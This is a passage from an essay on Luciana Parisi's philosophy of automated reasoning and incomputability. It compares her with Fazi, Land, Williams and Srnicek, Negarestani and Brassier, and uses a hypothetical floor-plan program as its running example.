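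A physical system with this property is hard to predict because nobody can measure its starting position exactly. In a computer, the starting value is an exact string of bits, and a second run on the same machine gives identical results. But there may be no faster way to learn the result than to run the program, so the architect may be unable to foresee the winning floor plan even though it follows from the code. This weakens the architect's claim to have designed it, which supports Parisi's argument. However, a one-line formula is enough to make this point, without Omega or the acceleration of automation.

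### Fazi's formal indeterminacy

The inequality doesn't affect the position of M. Beatrice Fazi, who wrote an essay on algorithms with Parisi in 2014. Díaz Alva distinguishes three meanings of contingency in computing: unstable operation, unpredictability, and the production of something new in reality. Fazi means the third, not glitches or surprises from sensors. In her view, a program that does exactly what its rules prescribe is already contingent because of what formal rules are.

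Fazi's argument draws on Gödel and Turing. Gödel's theorem means that mathematicians can always add further axioms to a formal system. Turing's machine divides the infinite into separate steps, and however many steps it takes, more remain. Fazi concludes that computation consists of quantities that nobody can fully count. She then gives the incomputable the role that possibilities play in Whitehead's conceptual prehension. On her account, each run of a program is a process of becoming determinate, whereas critics of computing see only the playback of something already complete. This kind of novelty isn't measured in bits, so a proof that the output contains no extra bits can't refute it.

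Díaz Alva compares this with Mark Hansen's work, which finds novelty in what sensors and data add to the world's capacity to sense itself. Hansen's contingency depends on contact between machines and their surroundings, while Fazi's belongs to the formal structure alone. Díaz Alva considers the two accounts complementary, but for Parisi they look more like alternatives. She wants patternless data that automated systems actually process, which contact with the world can supply. She also wants the source of that data to lie within the algorithm, where Fazi finds indeterminacy but no need for patternless data.

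Fazi's argument also has a gap. Even if more steps are always possible, the steps already taken are not indeterminate. Adding 7 and 5 ends after a fixed number of steps, and no unprovable statement affects it. Gödel's theorem leaves no finished calculation undecided, because any system strong enough for the theorem to apply can prove, of every program that halts, that it halts and what it outputs. If such a system is consistent and cannot settle whether a program halts, that program runs forever. Fazi can accept this, because her claim is about what computing is, not how any calculation turns out. This is harder for Parisi to accept, since she needs the incomputable to change what automated systems do.

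## Parisi among left accelerationists, rationalist inhumanists and Nick Land

The other contributors to the last part of the reader don't base their arguments on incomputability. They disagree with Parisi, and with each other, about what reasoning is and whether anyone can take machines away from the market that produced them. Those disagreements would remain even if her mathematics were sound.

### Repurposing machines or letting capital run

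In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS*, Williams and Srnicek argue that capitalism now holds technology back. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day. Williams and Srnicek say capitalism has instead produced patent wars, slightly better gadgets and work that people take home. They want to keep the existing systems of production, finance and logistics but have them "repurposed towards common ends" (p. 355).

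Williams and Srnicek's case depends on separating a tool from the people who direct it. For example, they blame the failure of financial models in 2008 on the authority people gave them, not on the mathematics, and they want the left to learn the same techniques. Their precedents are Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to combine computing, economic modelling and democratic control, and Soviet experiments with linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits. Neither succeeded, which they attribute to the political and technological constraints of the time.

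The floor-plan program shows how simple repurposing can be. If a landlord had it reward rent per square metre, a housing cooperative could make it reward daylight instead by changing only the score. Williams and Srnicek don't claim that a whole economy is this easy to repurpose. They accept that most current platforms favour capitalist relations, and say that technology is never enough without political action. They therefore call for popular control of the media, an alliance of scattered groups of workers, and new left-wing institutions to develop ideas.

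Nick Land, a leading figure in the CCRU, thinks such a programme would slow the process it claims to accelerate. In "Teleoplexy" he starts from how capital grows. People save instead of consuming and spend the savings on tools. The tools produce more, and part of the gain buys better tools. Technology and commerce form a single loop that feeds on its own output and accelerates unless something restrains it. For Land, regulation and central banking are restraints, like the governor that keeps an engine at a steady speed, and a left-wing government that took over the machinery would be another.

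Land agrees with longtime critics of capitalism that it turns means into ends, so that its machinery grows for its own sake, but he does not object to this. He calls this twisting of purpose "teleoplexy" and equates it with intelligence. He expects prices eventually to steer investment into machines that copy and improve themselves.

Competition gives Land's view some support. A firm that uses the gains from a new machine to shorten the working day may fall behind a rival that buys a second machine, whatever either owner would prefer. But this shows only that markets reward reinvestment, not that other institutions can't develop technology. Williams and Srnicek say Land believes that "capitalist speed alone" could produce a technological singularity. That is close to his position, although he also thinks states and research institutions might take part in the process, and might divert or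 abort it.

Their main objection is that Land confuses speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast, but within limits that never change. They want a "navigational" acceleration, in which people can explore different directions. Cunningham replies that speeding up and steering are different things, and that a single word can't cover both. He thinks repurposing belongs to an older Marxist tradition of taking over the means of production, which never needed the idea of acceleration. He also finds that the manifesto doesn't make clear who would do the steering.

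### Reason as something a reasoner answers to

In *The Labor of the Inhuman*, Negarestani distinguishes being able to acknowledge a law from simply being bound by one. A falling stone is bound by gravity, but a driver who stops at a red light acknowledges a rule, because she could have broken it, can explain why she didn't, and would accept that breaking it was wrong. Drawing on Sellars and the American philosopher Robert Brandom, Negarestani describes reasoning as a game of giving and asking for reasons.

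Anyone who makes a commitment in this game also takes on its consequences, including those nobody foresaw. Suppose the founders of a state declare that everyone subject to its laws should have a say in making them, but let only landowners vote. The people they exclude can appeal to that principle, and the founders have to change either the principle or the franchise. Negarestani thinks the idea of humanity works the same way. Those who commit themselves to it have to keep working out what it requires, a process he calls inhumanism, and the result may look very little like their original picture of it.

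This explains why Negarestani insists on norms. Replacing the old picture is merely a change unless some standard shows that the picture was mistaken. But the standard doesn't have to belong to human beings. He says that rational agency need not be biological. If reasoning consists of practices that people can break down into simpler abilities, none of which is reasoning by itself, then a machine could in principle acquire those abilities.

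Ray Brassier defends a similar project against the charge of hubris in "Prometheanism and its Critics". His main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who fears that technologies for re-engineering human beings will upset a fragile balance between what people are given and what they make. Brassier asks where this balance lies. Dupuy cites the social critic Ivan Illich, for whom birth, suffering and death mark the limits. But medicine has relieved much suffering that people once thought unavoidable, so an earlier generation would have drawn the line in the wrong place. Brassier adds that although people can find meaning in suffering, they don't need to suffer to find it. He also argues that if nobody designed the world, it has no design for people to respect.

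Dupuy retells a story in which a golem, a man-made living creature, asks its maker to destroy it because it has brought disorder into creation. Brassier replies that the story assumes a natural order without saying what it is. His reply helps Parisi by removing one objection to artificial reason, that it is artificial.

He also calls rationality "the faculty of generating and being bound by rules". By itself, this definition would cover the second version of the floor-plan program, which makes rules and then follows them. But Brassier also wants to defend people's right to claim that things are not as they should be, and to judge some uses of technology better than others. The program makes no claims or judgments of this kind.

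### Is novelty enough?

Mackay and Avanessian present Parisi and Negarestani as rejecting related false choices. Parisi won't choose between universal laws imposed from above and matter that organizes itself, and Negarestani won't choose between reason as total mastery and giving up any special claim for reason. The pairing is fair, and the two have more in common than the editors mention, since both think reason serves its own ends and revises its own rules. They disagree about what makes a revision rational. For Parisi, the purpose of reason is to add novelty to the chain of causes. Negarestani denies that liberation consists in "the irruption of novelty" and describes liberation as a continuing kind of work.

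In *The Missing Subject of Accelerationism*, his *Mute* magazine review of the reader, O'Sullivan (2014) misses what Parisi is arguing against. He credits her with an interest in inductive reasoning and says her speculative reason fits with the "intelligence of materials", but both ideas belong to the school she criticizes. The mistake is understandable because she describes that school at length before objecting to it. He is right that she doesn't mourn a life without algorithms and that she thinks automation has freed speculation from the human subject.

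The second version of the floor-plan program fails Negarestani's test. Its rule that every bathroom must adjoin the kitchen binds the next thousand plans, but the program can't explain what the rule is for. If a tenant complains that steam gets into the kitchen, the program can't treat the complaint as a reason against the rule. It will drop the rule only if a later batch of high-scoring plans happens to lack the feature. The third version, which began to reward the number of routes through the flat, produces more novelty but does no better on the test unless it can defend that change.

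A language model attached to the program could now supply a defence, and could even concede the tenant's point. That would matter only if the stated reasons affected the plans. An engineer could test whether they do by refuting the reason given for a rule, such as the one that places the bathrooms, and seeing whether the program stops applying it.

Parisi could use Whitehead to reply that this test starts too late. Before anyone can defend a new norm, someone has to entertain it as a possibility and find it attractive. Whitehead's conceptual prehension covers this stage and requires neither language nor an audience. Negarestani leaves some room for this reply. He denies that norms can rest on explicit rules alone, since each rule would need another rule to explain how to apply it. People must therefore have followed norms in practice before they could state them. Parisi could argue that machines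 might do the same.

This is a good argument that reasoning needs a source of new possibilities, and that the exchange of reasons may not be that source. But such a source isn't enough for reasoning, since rolling dice can also produce layouts that no architect has considered. In Negarestani's account, the practices that come before explicit rules are social, and their participants already treat some moves as correct and others as mistakes. Whitehead also requires speculation to be tested against facts. On either view a reasoner must be able to get something wrong, and Parisi's 2014 essay doesn't explain how an algorithm could be wrong by its own standards.

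### Can automation have ends that are not capital's?

Parisi refers to "technocapital" throughout the 2014 essay without explaining the term much, but she seems to mean capitalism that works through automated technology. In her view, it benefits from the material school's picture of matter as a source of endless variety, a picture she calls a "technocapitalist illusion". It also makes money from reasoning itself, by turning huge quantities of data into rules. But she thinks the acceleration of automation also has a "less tractable tendency", the growth of the algorithms' second nature.

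This puts her at odds with both Land and the manifesto. Land treats the growth of machinery and the growth of capital as one process with one end. Williams and Srnicek think machines can serve whatever ends people win the power to give them. If algorithms have purposes of their own, both views are wrong. That is as much a problem for the cooperative as for the landlord, because the third version of the floor-plan program could abandon daylight as easily as rent.

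Parisi doesn't discuss this problem. She makes no political demands, proposes no institutions and names no group that might act on her conclusions. A philosophical essay about computation doesn't need a political programme, but if she is right that algorithms can redirect their own purposes, anyone who hopes to use them for political ends needs to know whether people can still influence those purposes.

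Cunningham cites "Automated Architecture" as a more developed version of the accelerationist manifesto's hints about retooling high-frequency trading. But the essay doesn't mention high-frequency trading, which Parisi took up a year later, and it doesn't propose retooling anything. Cunningham's distinction between speeding up and steering is more relevant to her argument. Even if faster automation produced new rules more quickly, that wouldn't show that the rules led anywhere worthwhile.

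Cunningham also doubts that capital merely feeds on a creativity that exists beneath it, whether in the commons or in "some more inhuman, machinic force of speculative reason". He argues that labour and technology take shape within capitalism, so nobody can simply separate them from it. He concludes that repurposing machines will be harder than the manifesto suggests, but not that every machine is entirely capitalist.

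Parisi begins her 2015 essay with research by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, who found many extreme stock market events lasting less than a second and linked their spread to the financial collapse of 2008 (p. 126). Trading programs can evidently do things that their owners never wanted. But this doesn't show that the programs have purposes of their own, any more than a bridge's collapse shows that the bridge has. Trading firms usually switch off programs that keep losing money, so most of the programs that remain are profitable. Land can explain this selection more easily than Parisi can. Williams and Srnicek could answer that different owners would keep different programs, but ownership would have to change first.

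O'Sullivan argues that another obstacle is that capitalism also shapes people's desires and anxieties. He says accelerationists who discuss only reason and technology leave this out. If he is right, the members of the cooperative might ask their program for much the same flats the landlord wanted.

### Parisi's later answers

In the 2015 essay, Parisi gives a fuller argument for separating automation from capital. She accepts much of the philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato's view that credit reports, assessments and databases are machinery for governing people through debt. Interactive systems learn from their surroundings, and capital uses them to turn unpredictable behaviour into something it can calculate and sell (pp. 128–130). But she thinks randomness inside computation is different, because it "exceeds the plan for technocapital's instrumentalization of reason" (p. 134).

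The distinction fails because, as the previous section explained, a closed program produces almost no patternless data of its own. The remaining unpredictability comes from users and surroundings, and Parisi says capital already exploits that kind. She herself warns against "naïve enthusiasm", since capital also profits from the computation of infinity (p. 135), but her claim that capital can't contain automated thought still depends on randomness inside the program.

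In *Reprogramming Decisionism*, Parisi (2017) puts less weight on axioms and more on hypotheses. She argues that some learning machines reason because they make conjectures about missing information. Her example is RankBrain, a part of Google's search system that infers what people mean when they lack the exact search terms. This improves on the 2014 account, because a guess about what someone meant can be wrong. She also has a new reason to care about error, which is that the automated communication behind post-truth politics values a quick, clear decision above a correct one. She calls this "technological decisionism", but she doesn't explain how a machine would come to prefer the correct decision.

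The same article brings her closer to Williams and Srnicek. Parisi accepts that algorithms target populations and reproduce biases. She observes that instruments are "already doing politics" and asks how to reorient them towards reasoning that can reformulate aims. Parisi, who had written about design, takes as her precedent New Brutalist architecture, with its exposed structure, modular blocks and elevated streets. The precedent leaves open who would reorient the instruments and how.

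Parisi (2019), in *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality*, rethinks the relation between means and ends, drawing on the American pragmatist John Dewey. On her reading of Dewey, using an instrument can give a reason to change the aim, whereas people usually think of an instrument as serving an aim already chosen. An architect who asks for short corridors, for example, may learn from the resulting plans that privacy matters more. Parisi now says that inquirers can confirm, discard or revise their starting truths in light of the results, which partly supplies the test that her earlier axioms lacked.

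She also asks how to distinguish what machines learn from what they merely reproduce. One of her examples is *Cat or Human* (2013), by the artists Shinseungback Kimyonghun, in which software for detecting cats' faces picks out human faces, and vice versa. Parisi treats such misrecognition as part of automated reasoning. It may well lead viewers to reconsider what a face is, but nothing in the work as she describes it allows the software to detect its mistake.

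In another 2019 article, "The alien subject of AI", Parisi contrasts the accelerationist hope of repurposing technology with the view of the collective Tiqqun, who see cybernetics as an extended policing of life. She thinks both sides treat the machine as an instrument, and she connects the image of the machine as servant with colonialism and slavery. Giving the machine a new master would therefore not be enough. She proposes that technology could have a subject of its own. This differs from the subject O'Sullivan found missing, since he wanted an account of human feeling.

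Parisi's use of the philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva also complicates the dispute with Negarestani. Da Silva connects the ideal of a self-determining, rational subject with the production of race. If the people who set the standards of reason denied others the standing to give reasons, answering to those standards looks less neutral. Negarestani could accept this criticism and still keep his test, because an argument that a norm wrongly excludes people is itself a reason to revise the norm.

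By 2025 colonialism had become a prominent theme in Parisi's work. Duke University lists two articles from that year, "Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics" and "Recursive apocalypse". The abstract of the second places fascism within the continuous logic of what Parisi calls "recursive colonialism". In computing, a recursive procedure applies itself to its own results. In 2014 Parisi had looked to algorithms working on their own results for new axioms, but the recursion described in this abstract keeps an old form of domination going.
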